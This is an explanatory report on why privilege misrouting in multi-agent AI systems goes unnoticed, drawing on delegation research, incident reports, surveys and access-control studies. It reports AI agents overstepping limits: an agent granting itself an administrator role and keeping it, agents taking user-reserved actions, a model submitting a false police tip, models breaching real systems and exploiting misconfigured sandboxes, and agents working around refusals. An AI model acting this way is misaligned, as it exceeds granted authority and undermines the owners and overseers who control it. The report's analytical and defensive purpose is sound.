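# Why privilege misrouting in multi-agent AI deployments goes unnoticed for days

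## What is privilege misrouting between AI agents?

Privilege misrouting is a fault in software that divides work among several AI agents. An agent receives a task, credential or permission meant for another agent or for none, and the system keeps working. The phrase is a working label, not a standard term. Researchers have described similar faults under other names, but no published study appears to measure how long this one lasts. Evidence on its duration has to come from wrong settings in ordinary software and from the incidents and experiments with AI agents in 2025 and 2026.

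An agent here is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, with tools that let it query a database, send an email or issue a refund. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parties in a system of agents into five layers. From top to bottom, they are the person who makes a request, the organisation that runs the system and supplies its credentials, the orchestrator that breaks the request into tasks, the sub-agents that do the tasks, and the databases, mail servers and payment services that the agents act on. Authority starts with the person and should shrink at each step down.

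### How a deployment decides who may do what

An imaginary company runs 12 agents with 40 tools over 200 resources, such as customer records, ledgers and mailboxes, and handles 10,000 tasks a day. One agent issues refunds and another writes summaries. The company must allow or forbid every combination of agent, tool and resource, which makes 12 × 40 × 200 = 96,000 decisions. It makes them in bulk, through its routing, tool lists, roles, credentials and delegation rules, so a mistake in any of these can change many of them at once.

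Routing determines which agent gets a task. The orchestrator may look up each type of task in a routing table, or a language model may choose an agent by reading a short description of each. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the developer writes a description of every subagent, and Claude uses these to decide when to delegate, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes two arrangements. In a handoff, a specialist agent takes control of the conversation. When agents serve as tools, a manager agent stays in control and calls the specialist for a bounded job, such as a summary. The routing model also makes a handoff by calling a tool. In OpenAI's software kit, for example, it passes a customer to the Refund Agent by calling `transfer_to_refund_agent`, so one wrong tool call is enough to send a task to the wrong agent.

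Whether a router sends a task to the right agent depends largely on what the router reads. *OrchestraBench* (2026), a benchmark of orchestration failures, tested several routers on 26 cases labelled by experts. In ten of them, the task's surface flags were missing or misleading, although the written description made the intent plain. A router that matched flags got all ten wrong, while a simple statistical comparison of words and a language model each got all ten right. The researchers picked those ten as a worst case for flag matching, so the result shows how a router can go wrong but is little evidence of how often that happens.

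An agent's tool list and role limit what it can do with a task it receives. A role is a bundle of permissions that an administrator grants together, which saves labour but is coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions should vary with the customer and the state of the ticket but don't. Defaults also affect what an agent can do. In Claude Code, a subagent whose definition contains no tool list inherits every tool available to subagents. If the main conversation runs in certain permission modes, including one that skips permission prompts, the subagent runs in that mode too, even if its own definition specifies another.

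A credential is the key or token that an agent presents to a service. The simplest kind, a static API key, works for whoever holds it, so the service cannot tell which agent is using it. Tokens under OAuth, the common standard for delegated access, carry scopes such as `email.send`. A scope like this specifies an operation but not the task, the recipient or the person the agent is acting for.

An agent that receives a task can also pass part of it on to another agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives the rule that most writers on the subject favour: an agent that sub-delegates should pass on access only to the resources that the subtask needs. Surapani and colleagues apply the rule to a case much like the company's, in which an agent given a "summarize" subtask should not inherit write privileges. The standards now in use do not enforce this rule. They can record who acted for whom,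 but, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, recording the chain does not narrow the authority that passes along it. Someone has to build in that narrowing at each hop, and can forget to do so.

### Permission and delegation

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes two sets of actions that people in this field often confuse. P is the set of actions the platform lets an agent take, and D is the set someone has assigned to it. D normally sits inside P. Software enforces P, but D depends on process, review and convention, so no program stops an agent from acting outside it. Kanchi defines a violation as an action that changes state and lies in P but outside D (P \ D). Kanchi's experiments concern agents that cross into each other's work, but the distinction applies equally well to routing faults.

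Some gap between P and D is normal, because roles change slowly, assignments change hourly, and no organisation rewrites its access policy for every ticket. Kanchi concludes that the gap is not a misconfiguration, which seems right for the gap as a whole but does not hold for every part of it. A company that lets its refund agent work on any customer's refund, when today's ticket concerns only one, has accepted a coarse role for convenience. If its summarising agent can also issue refunds without anyone there knowing, no one has accepted that permission. Privilege misrouting belongs to the part of P \ D that no one chose. It often takes the form of an over-grant, a permission that an agent holds and should not. Over-grants are harder to notice than missing permissions, because an agent that lacks something it needs will fail where people can see it.

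D needs a source separate from the router's assignments. If the company infers what an agent was supposed to do from what the router sent it, every misrouted task counts as an assigned task and the fault goes undetected. Kanchi determines ownership from a versioned record of who has been given what, and never infers it from resource names. Without a similar record, a company has no D to compare with P.

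### Three forms of the fault

A legitimate task can go to the wrong agent, as when a refund request reaches the summarising agent. If that agent has no refund tool, the customer gets a paragraph about a refund that never happened and eventually complains. If its tool list is broad enough to include refunds, the refund goes through and nothing looks wrong. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) reviewed 944 problem reports from 21 open-source projects. The largest category was orchestration and execution, which includes cases where routing or delegation picks the wrong agent. However, these reports cover only the problems that somebody noticed.

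An agent can receive a credential it should not have along with a task, even when the task was sent to the right agent. Surapani and colleagues call the wider pattern "authority drift", in which the permission in force when an agent calls a tool is broader, harder to attribute or longer-lived than the authority granted at the start.

A role can also attach to the wrong agent. Anthropic documents a minor example in Claude Code. If two definition files in the same agents directory declare the same name, the program loads only one of them, depending on the order in which the file system reads them. A request for "the summariser" could then start an agent with tools meant for a different one. Claude Code also ignores fields it does not recognise without reporting an error, so a developer who misspells the field that denies tools gets a subagent that still has them. A setup check reports the duplicate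 names and a debug log lists the unknown fields, but developers have to check them. A wrongly assigned role has wider effects than a misdirected task or credential because it affects everything the agent does until someone corrects it.

### Faults and attacks

A confused deputy is a program that someone misleads into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy recounts a case in *The Confused Deputy* in which a user told a compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, so it destroyed the billing records.

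According to Hardy, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when they later gave the compiler an extra permission. The same thing can happen when agents talk to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and sends a request to an agent that has it. The second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction.

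Deliberate attacks can have effects similar to those of privilege misrouting. The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that perfect protection against prompt injection would still leave a second problem, because a misconfigured chain of agents or an out-of-date membership record can expose data without an attacker. The two problems probably leave different traces. A filter can look for an injected instruction in the text, whereas a misrouted task consists of ordinary text and a valid credential.

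*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take actions the user has reserved for later approval, with no attacker involved. In its 600 everyday office tasks, the tools for those actions stayed available. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter could also see the tool that faxes it. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervising agents and 19.8% with three. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth alone may not explain the rise. This isn't quite misrouting, because the experimenters made the tools available on purpose and it was the user's restriction that failed to reach the agents. But it does show that ordinary delegation can lead agents to act outside D.

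Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and traced each kind of attack from the attacker's starting position, through the exchanges between agents, to the damage. Much of the survey applies to privilege misrouting. One heading covers which agents hold tool permissions, credentials or control of the routing, and another covers the point at which a message or delegation leads an agent to use a privilege. The survey's eight recurring attack paths include manipulation of routing and roles, and escalation through delegation. When delegated authority has effects outside its original purpose or scope, Yang and colleagues call the result a "transitive authorization failure".

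However, every path on the map begins with an adversary, so the map leaves out faults caused by an engineer who edits a routing table in good faith. The survey also finds that in many studies the agents, their connections and their roles are fixed before the run begins, so rerouting and role changes during operation are less studied.

### A routing change, and three waits

Suppose the company's routing table has a row for each type of task, with one column for the agent and another for the credential sent with the task. Requests to summarise a refund dispute used to go to the refund agent. An engineer moves them to the summarising agent, which is cheaper, but updates only the agent column. From then on, 1% of the company's tasks, or 100 a day, reach the summarising agent with the refund agent's write credential attached. Every task still completes, and the summaries are fine. The agent's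 D is still to read the dispute and write the summary, but its P now includes paying out money.

Time to detection runs from the start of a fault to the moment a person knows of it, and it divides into three waits.

The first wait lasts until the summarising agent uses the stray credential to take an action in P \ D that changes something. If n tasks a day carry the credential and each has a small chance q of leading the agent to use it, the wait averages 1/(nq) days. If q is zero, the wait never ends. With n = 100 and q at one in a thousand, the average is ten days. With q at 2.7%, the rate that Xu and colleagues found under a single level of supervisors, it is about nine hours. But their tasks put the forbidden action right beside the permitted work, and a plain request for a summary should lead to it much less often. Nobody seems to have measured q for a fault like this one.

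The next wait lasts until someone notices the effect, and its length depends mostly on how large the effect is and who is affected. Xu and colleagues report that in July 2026 a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised. Damage on that scale is hard to miss, but a refund of ordinary size can easily go unnoticed if the customer had asked for one, because the customer has no reason to report it.

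The last delay is the time it takes to trace the effect to its cause. Suppose an accountant queries a refund. The payment service logged the refund agent's credential, so the inquiry starts with that agent, even though it did nothing. Surapani and colleagues observe that checks at the service itself often identify only the credential holder, not the chain of delegation behind the call. Kanchi describes a related difficulty in which the log records such a step as the agent's own sanctioned action, and the configuration that allowed it later looks unrelated. The accountant has to trace a valid refund, made under a valid credential, to one cell in a routing table that an engineer left unchanged.

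## How long do these faults last, and who finds them?

The closest thing to a measurement of how long misrouting lasts is a record of silent failures in one AI system. Those failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Other published incidents lasted from two hours to perhaps twelve weeks, though few of them are strictly misrouting. In surveys, most companies say they could catch and stop an overreaching agent within hours, but the surveys don't cover the time before an agent first uses a misrouted permission.

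### Eight weeks of silent failures

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant that Wu designed, owns and runs. It is built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, and exchanges messages with its user over WhatsApp and Discord. It also runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as an evening digest, and can use language models from eight providers. The system has run on a single Mac since early March 2026. By June it had 4,286 unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of code, and 827 other checks on whether the system obeyed rules that Wu had written.

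Wu defines a silent failure as one whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. The study covers all 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, continued for some time while every automated indicator showed no problem, and ended with a full written analysis. For each incident, Wu reconstructed the timeline, to the minute where the logs allowed, and looked for both what triggered the fault and what hid it.

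Wu groups the incidents by mechanism and gives a rough range of durations for each group, but no median. Faults went unnoticed for hours to days in five incidents where a software layer suppressed an error or removed its cause, and for about as long in four where a language model turned an error into plausible text. Four more, in which the code relied on a wrong assumption about its environment, went unnoticed for days. Operating system quirks could stay hidden for weeks. The largest group, with eight incidents, covers steps that nobody carried out and diagnostic tools that were themselves blocked. It includes the 60-day case, in which macOS had been denying a backup job access to the disk.

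The range of 13 hours to 60 days is approximate. Wu also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed, and a batch of checks that ran empty code for months. Still, every group includes faults that went unnoticed for days, so the premise holds for this one system.

The complexity of the code had little to do with how long a failure lasted. Errors in the code itself were short-lived because a test or the next run exposed them. The failures that went unnoticed for a long time came from places where no test runs, such as the layout of files on the live machine, the operating system's policies, and differences between the declared settings and those in force. Routing tables and role assignments often sit in the same kind of place, which is a reason to expect misrouting faults to be among the longer-lived ones, although none of Wu's incidents tests this directly.

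In Wu's experience, detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair. At that ratio, a fault that went unnoticed for five days would take about one to twelve hours to fix.

### Who noticed

People found about 70% of the failures by reading what the assistant had sent. The first signs were mundane: a digest looked shallow, yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived, or a message came in two windows instead of one. Wu eventually set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, with no coding allowed, and kept finding more this way than the automated checks did.

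Unit tests found almost none of the failures, partly because Wu chose silent incidents, and a fault that a test catches never becomes silent. Other faults appeared only when code that had worked on the Linux development machine ran on the live Mac. Wu also had a language model criticise the previous day's output, and it found several real problems, including two bugs in itself. Wu gives no percentages for these other channels, describes all the shares as qualitative, and warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

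Another reason to doubt that the 70% would carry over to misrouting is that a reader can catch only faults that change the text. In the imaginary company the summaries are fine, so someone could read them all without noticing the misrouting. If the detector that found the most faults in Wu's study had been useless, those faults would presumably have gone unnoticed for longer.

### The closest cases to a permission fault

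Few of the 22 incidents concern permissions. The five-day case is one of the more relevant because it shows how a control can stop working while the rest of the system keeps running.

A component looked for a registry file in three locations, but the deployment process had put the file somewhere else. The component then switched to an unfiltered mode and ran that way for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the log entry. A companion feature that should have recorded health scores for other parts of the system to use never ran. The unit tests passed throughout because their sample files were where the code expected them.

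Engineers call this failing open, which means that when a check cannot run, the system allows whatever the check might have stopped. Wu does not specify what the filter kept out, so we can't count this as a privilege fault. But a permission filter with the same design would have given agents unfiltered access for five days, with one line in a log as the only evidence.

In the 13-hour case, an agent held a permission it should not have had. After dealing with an alert, it wrote "task complete" notes in a file that it treated as scratch paper, but the software running the agent treats that file as a control file. When the file isn't empty, the model receives an instruction to reply with a bare acknowledgement if nothing needs attention, and the gateway strips that acknowledgement from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, every message the user sent got a blank reply. Wu's remedy was to stop the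 agent's general file tools from writing to control files.

The 13 hours run from the agent's first harmful use of the permission to the discovery of the problem. The agent had probably had the permission since Wu set up the system, at least a month earlier. The excess permission therefore probably went undetected for weeks, even though its consequences were about as conspicuous as they could be.

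All of this evidence comes from one system on one computer over eight weeks. Wu ran it with Claude, which helped build the system, write the incident analyses and classify the incidents, and also drafted the paper. No independent reviewer checked the classification. Only solved incidents qualified, so any failure that was still silent in June is missing. The system was about three months old by then, so no failure could have stayed silent for longer than that. Wu acknowledges that the true upper end of the range is unknown.

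### Public incidents

Companies sometimes publish enough detail for outsiders to work out how long a fault lasted. On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, released a server that let AI applications reach its customers' data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's disclosure, reports that a bug could have let users in one organisation see another's data. The bug appears to have been there from the first release. Asana identified it on 4 June, 34 days after the release, and took the server offline. There was no sign of an attack or that anyone had looked at another organisation's data. UpGuard does not say how Asana found the bug.

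Customers waited longer to learn of the fault. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) reproduces Asana's status notices. The 5 June notice describes the server as undergoing maintenance, and no notice mentioned a bug until 16 June, when Asana also notified the customers who might have been affected. Their time to detection was 46 days. The fault resembles misrouting because access meant for one organisation's AI tools could reach another's, but the parties were separate customers of a shared server, with no orchestrator dividing work between them.

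The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault of early 2026 is harder to date. Administrators can set a policy that keeps Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, away from emails with a confidential label. A code error let Copilot Chat pick up such emails anyway if they were in the Sent Items or Drafts folder. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft's advisory followed on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February, 20 days after the first report. How long the error existed before that report is unknown, though the article raises the possibility that it had been there all along.

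The same author, who helps write a guide to Microsoft 365, had an affected account and did not notice the fault until a reader left a comment. The author then sent a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny", labelled it confidential and asked Copilot what it knew. Copilot declined to reveal the contents because the fix had already arrived. In late January, the same test would probably have exposed the fault within minutes.

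Microsoft said in its defence, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That may well be true of the users, since the emails were their own, but Copilot was reading material that an administrator had placed off limits to it. A check on user permissions alone would have found nothing wrong, because the over-grant was in the agent's permissions.

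Anthropic's false police tip went unreported for longer than any of these. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form with an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report of 9 October. As part of an automated test, the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

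Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable and put it at two months. That delay includes both detecting the tip and reporting it, so detection alone could have taken anything up to 81 days. The tip had ended up as spam, so no detective followed it up. That limited the harm, but it probably also removed the best chance of someone outside Anthropic discovering what had happened. The task went to the intended model with the intended tools, and the weakness was in the instructions, so the case resembles misrouting mainly in how long it went unnoticed.

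A clearer over-grant occurred during Anthropic's cybersecurity testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems before their release. No attacker was involved. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, which gave the models a permission that no agent was meant to have.

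Anthropic has since shown that software, and not only a person reading the output, can find faults of this sort, at least afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over the transcripts of recent internal evaluations. The monitors found various misconfigured sandboxes (the sealed environments in which models run during tests) that models had made use of, though none of these had led to a compromise of outside systems. In this search, though, Anthropic had the transcripts and knew what kind of fault to look for.

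### A case closed in two hours

A permission fault at Meta in March 2026 reportedly lasted only two hours before the company corrected it. The account in Roval AI's *The confused deputy problem* draws on press reports, and Roval AI sells software for overseeing agents. An engineer had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without asking the colleague first. The engineer followed its advice and widened access to a set of resources, which made proprietary code, business strategies and user data visible to engineers who had no right to see them.

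Here a person changed the setting and the excess access went to people, which probably made the fault easier to find. The engineer had just made the change by hand, so there was little history to search once someone reported the problem. And an employee who comes across unfamiliar data can ask why it is there, whereas a summarising agent with a credential it doesn't need will probably just finish the summary. Roval AI does not report who noticed the fault, so this explanation is a guess.

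*I Watched an AI Agent Fabricate $47,000 in Expenses Before Anyone Noticed* (Ugochukwu, 2026) includes a story that seems at first to be a better match for misrouting. A cloud company's agent managed deployments on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. After an error message named an administrator role that the agent lacked, it gave itself the role through the ordinary interfaces, finished the deployment and kept the role. A security audit discovered this five days later.

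No one can check this story, which would otherwise be an excellent example. It comes from an opinion piece, and a non-disclosure agreement keeps the company anonymous. The article's chronology is also unreliable elsewhere, since Ugochukwu attributes a comparison of AI incidents in 2025 and 2024 to surveys that vendors ran in late 2024. The story is therefore an anecdote, and its agreement with Wu's five days doesn't count as evidence.

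| Incident | Fault | Duration | Who found it | Misrouting? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant, 2026 | Component could not find a file and ran unfiltered | 5 days | Not specified | Resembles it; purpose of the filter unknown | Wu |
| Personal assistant, 2026 | Agent could write to a file that muted its replies | 13 hours after first harmful use; permission probably weeks older | Presumably the user | Over-grant to one agent | Wu |
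| Asana, 2025 | AI tools could reach other organisations' data | 34 days | Asana | Close, but between customers | UpGuard |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | Assistant read emails that a policy had excluded | Start unknown; 20 days from first report to fix | Customers | Over-grant to one agent | Office365ITPros |
| False police tip, 2026 | Instructions did not rule out submitting forms | Up to 81 days | Anthropic | Resembles it | Bot Mutiny, CBS News |
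| Meta, 2026 | Engineer widened access on an agent's advice | 2 hours | Not reported | Resembles it; access went to people | Roval AI |
| Unnamed cloud company, 2025 | Agent gave itself an administrator role | 5 days | Security audit | Over-grant to one agent, if true | Ugochukwu |

None of the seven cases involved one agent in a group receiving another's task or credential. Averaging the durations would also be a mistake. Companies tend to publish incidents that caused harm or embarrassment, so many faults fixed within the hour never become public. Faults that nobody has found are also missing, which biases the average in the opposite direction.

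### What companies say about themselves

The strongest evidence against the premise comes from a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates prepared for Cequence, a security company. Cequence describes the sample as 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, all deploying or evaluating AI agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 32.2% said they could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action automatically within minutes. Nearly 55% said they would need hours and manual steps. Another 8% said they would find out at a scheduled review, and 4% only after measurable damage.

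That makes about 87% who put the time at hours or less. In Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, only seven of the 202 respondents said they most often first learned of such behaviour from a customer or partner. Cequence sells protection for AI agents and would gain more from alarming answers than reassuring ones, so its sponsorship probably doesn't explain the respondents' confidence.

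The answers are limited because respondents were estimating what their organisations can do, and those still evaluating agents may have had no incident to go on. The estimates also count time only from the moment an agent oversteps. If the summarising agent held its stray credential for ten days and an alert went off ten minutes after the first refund, a security manager could truthfully answer "minutes".

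Companies' experience is a poor guide to how long these faults last, because companies can report only the faults they have noticed. Suppose two kinds of fault begin equally often, but one takes a day to discover and the other takes 100 days. A company that has run agents for two months will have found nearly all the faults of the first kind and none of the second. It would report that detection takes about a day, even though half of its faults will last more than three months.

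Just over 46% of the companies in EMA's survey also said they could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days. At least a third of respondents must have said this while also being among the 87% who expect to stop an overreaching agent within hours, since the two figures add up to 133%. TechInformed reports that just over a third of respondents knew of no out-of-scope action by an agent, while only 1% were unsure whether there had been one. More of them should have been unsure, given how many could not easily produce complete records.

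About 94% of the survey's respondents were also at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said they provision agents with least privilege, which means giving each one only the access its work requires.

Other surveys are less reassuring. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports on a survey of 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Detection and response took hours or even days, and only 16% of respondents were highly confident they could detect threats specific to agents. Zenity, another vendor, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

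Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, describes a survey of 1,100 decision-makers in which 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Broader questions seem to get more confident answers, and EMA's question about detection was fairly broad.

Self-reported detection times leave out faults in agents that companies don't know they have. In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% of organisations had AI agents in their environments that they hadn't known about.

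Wu suggests that operators of agent systems publish percentiles for how long their failures go undetected. For a misrouted permission, they would have to count from the change that created it. They should often be able to find the date of that change afterward. If the imaginary company keeps a history of its routing table, for example, it can look up when the engineer made the edit.

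## Why does a mistaken permission draw no complaint?

The engineer's edit to the routing table gave the summarising agent a credential and took nothing away from anyone, so nobody had a reason to complain. Access-control mistakes are often reported only when they block someone. A person who is wrongly refused access can't get on with the job and asks an administrator for help, while a person who is wrongly given access can still do everything they could do before and may not know that anything has changed.

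Xiang (2021) writes in *Detecting Access Control Misconfigurations with Change Validation* that users have less reason to report exposed data than an outage, because exposed data doesn't stop anyone from working. Shen, Shan and Zhou likewise write in *Multiview* that users contact administrators about refusals but rarely notice or complain about excessive permissions. Both works state this as background, not as a measured result. Wrongful refusals, by contrast, waste time and frustrate users, and Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2011) add in *Detecting and resolving policy misconfigurations in access-control systems* that the consequences in health care can be very severe.

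Saltzer and Schroeder warned in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that normal use does not reveal unwanted access paths, because people doing normal work don't try them. They advised refusing all access by default and listing what is allowed. A mistake in such a list usually leaves something out, so a legitimate request fails and someone soon finds the error. If the list instead contains what is forbidden, an omission leaves access open and no request fails.

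Two recent cases show the second kind of list failing. In *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025) examined 193 public configurations of popular web applications, packaged as Docker images, which bundle a program with its settings. They found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of the images. In one image, an administrator had added database files to a website, along with a rule to block file names ending in `.sql`. The rule missed a compressed copy ending in `.sql.gz`, which contained user and administrator account data. Another image, of the wiki program DokuWiki, blocked three sensitive directories but left out a fourth. Users had downloaded that image more than 10 million times. Some may have spotted the gap and fixed their own copy, but the image itself still had it.

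Claude Code gives a subagent every available tool when its definition has no tool list. A developer who forgets the list still gets a subagent that works, so they have no reason to check its tools.

The person harmed by an excess permission is usually the owner of the data or the money, who can't see who has access to it. People do sometimes complain. Customers reported the Copilot fault, presumably because the confidential emails were their own and they could see the assistant's answers. Xiang and colleagues say that excess permissions often stay hidden for a long time before they are found through permission reviews, red teams (people who attack a system to test it) or real security incidents.

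### How fixing a refusal creates an over-grant

Many excessive permissions are granted after someone complains about being denied access. Xiang, Wu and colleagues describe the usual sequence in *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics*. A user can't reach something they need, and an administrator under pressure to restore access quickly makes a change without checking what else it allows. The user is satisfied and the complaint is closed.

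The main evidence on how often administrators grant mistaken permissions comes from *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017). The study covered 486 real cases, some of them from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, according to *From Paranoia to Compliance* by Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues. In 38.1% of cases, the fix granted too much access and introduced a vulnerability, according to Shen's *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* (2022). Many of these mistakes came from trial and error.

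Trial and error tends to produce over-grants when the administrator checks only whether the failed request now succeeds. Any change that includes the missing permission will pass that test, no matter how much else it grants. Broad changes are also often easier to find than narrow ones. Shen and colleagues cite a forum question about the Apache web server in which the answer with the most votes was to disable its access control completely.

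The cases came from forums and mailing lists, where people tend to bring problems they couldn't solve themselves, so 38.1% may be too high for routine requests. It is also a share of fixes, not of all the permissions in an organisation.

Even so, a much lower rate would matter, because complaints correct wrongful refusals but not over-grants. Suppose the administrators at the imaginary company fix five wrongful refusals a month. At 38.1%, they would create about 23 over-grants in a year, and at a quarter of that rate, about six.

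Poor error messages make guesswork more likely. Shen examined the places in five widely used server programs where the code can refuse access. With default settings, between 14.1% and 64.7% of these places, depending on the program, logged no message. Many of the messages left out who had made the request, what they had tried to do or which resource was involved. In one example, a user could not download a file and the server log contained only "Permission denied". The administrator tried several fixes, some of which opened access to more users.

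### What happened when administrators could see the side effects

Shen and colleagues built Multiview to help administrators fix refusals without granting too much access. It works in a virtual copy of the system, where it switches access checks off and on to find the rule that caused the refusal. It then generates several possible changes, each meant to grant as little access as possible. It replays other requests to show how each change would affect the rest of the system, but the administrator still has to choose among them.

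They tested Multiview with 20 people, 11 working professionals and nine graduate students, on five problems based on real cases. Each participant worked on two or three problems with Multiview's report and the others without it, which gave ten attempts of each kind for every problem. Participants used a virtual machine with the relevant logs and settings, could search the web, and had up to 30 minutes per problem. A security expert then judged whether each fix was safe.

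Without the report, 22 of 50 attempts (44.0%) ended in an insecure fix, compared with one attempt (2.0%) when participants had it. Participants with the report also finished 62.0% faster on average, even though they had to read it.

| Problem | Insecure fixes without the report | Insecure fixes with the report |
|---|---|---|
| User in the wrong file-system group | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Server lacks permission to pass through a directory | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
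| User in the wrong group in the server's settings | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Address wrongly on a blacklist | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Access rules combined with the wrong logic | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Participants made the most mistakes on the problem in which a student volunteer needed to see this year's graduate applications, but only admissions officers could open the folder. Four participants made the volunteer an admissions officer, which also gave the volunteer access to sensitive files in other directories, such as financial records. Two let every student see the applications, and two loosened the permissions on the files, which were not the cause. In the directory problem, the log message was fairly specific, but three participants searched for it online and copied a command from a forum that opened the directories to every user on the machine.

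The gap between 22 and 1 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment can't show which part of the report helped. Participants saw the cause of the refusal, a short list of narrow fixes, and the side effects of each, and they may have just picked from the list. The one person who went wrong with the report had ignored the section on side effects, which is only weak evidence that this section mattered.

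A related experiment suggests that administrators make far fewer insecure fixes when they know the cause of an access problem. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, gave 32 administrators six real access problems, some with the original log messages and some with more informative ones. With the more informative messages, which did not list suggested fixes, insecure fixes fell from 27 to 1 and diagnosis was 64.2% faster.

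Both experiments probably show the tools at their best. The researchers chose the problems, and a participant with half an hour and no knowledge of an organisation may take more risks than an administrator who has to deal with the consequences. Multiview also could not diagnose 23 of the 112 real failures the team tried it on. Most of the research in this area comes from one group at the University of California, San Diego, so the agreement between these works is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

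The experiments measured how often people create over-grants, not how long they last. They explain why a company would have many over-grants, but the claim that nobody notices them rests on the argument about incentives and on cases like the DokuWiki image.

### The quiet half of a misrouting fault

None of these studies involved AI agents, so applying them to agents is an inference. When misrouting gives one agent a task, credential or permission, the mistake tends to go unnoticed. Another agent may lose it as a result, and that should be easier to notice because the second agent can no longer do its work.

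If the engineer had instead sent refund tasks out with the summarising agent's read-only credential, every refund would have failed. Customers would have asked where their money was, and someone would probably have found the bad entry in the routing table the same day.

In the running example, the refund agent still gets its write credential with every refund task. It has lost only the work of summarising disputes, which the summarising agent now does well enough. The fault therefore draws no complaint, because it grants a mistaken permission without removing one that an agent needs.

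A mistaken permission probably often draws no complaint because a system can copy a credential or a role without taking it from the agent that already had it. A task sent to the wrong agent, by contrast, doesn't reach the right one. Even then, the right agent doesn't wait for work it was never sent, and a customer has cause to complain only if the wrong agent can't finish the job.

Wrongful refusals may draw fewer complaints from agents than from people, since an agent that is refused access may find a way around the refusal instead of reporting it. When a refusal does reach a person, that person could respond as people did in the forum cases, by adding permissions to the agent's role until the failed tasks succeed and stopping there. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a day has many opportunities to do this.

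### One chance in 500

Suppose a fault misroutes 100 tasks a day and goes unnoticed for five days on average, a figure taken from Wu's unfiltered component only as an example. Someone then notices after an average of 500 tasks. If each task independently has the same chance *p* of alerting someone, that average is 1/*p*, so *p* is 1/500, or 0.2%.

The time before someone notices varies widely around that average. If *p* is 1 in 500, there is about an 18% chance that someone notices the fault on the first day. Half of such faults would be noticed within three and a half days, but about 37% would go unnoticed for more than five days and 6% for more than two weeks. At the same rate of misrouted tasks, the shortest and longest delays in Wu's approximate range, 13 hours and 60 days, correspond to a *p* of about 1 in 54 and about 1 in 6,000, respectively.

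The number also constrains how often the agent uses its stray credential. The summaries are fine, so the only thing anyone could notice is an unauthorised refund. *p* is then the chance *q* that a task leads to such a refund, multiplied by the chance that someone notices it. If *q* is one in a thousand, the first refund takes ten days on average, so the average silence can't be five days. If *q* is Xu and colleagues' 2.7%, five days of silence would include 13 or 14 unauthorised refunds, so someone would notice only about one in 14.

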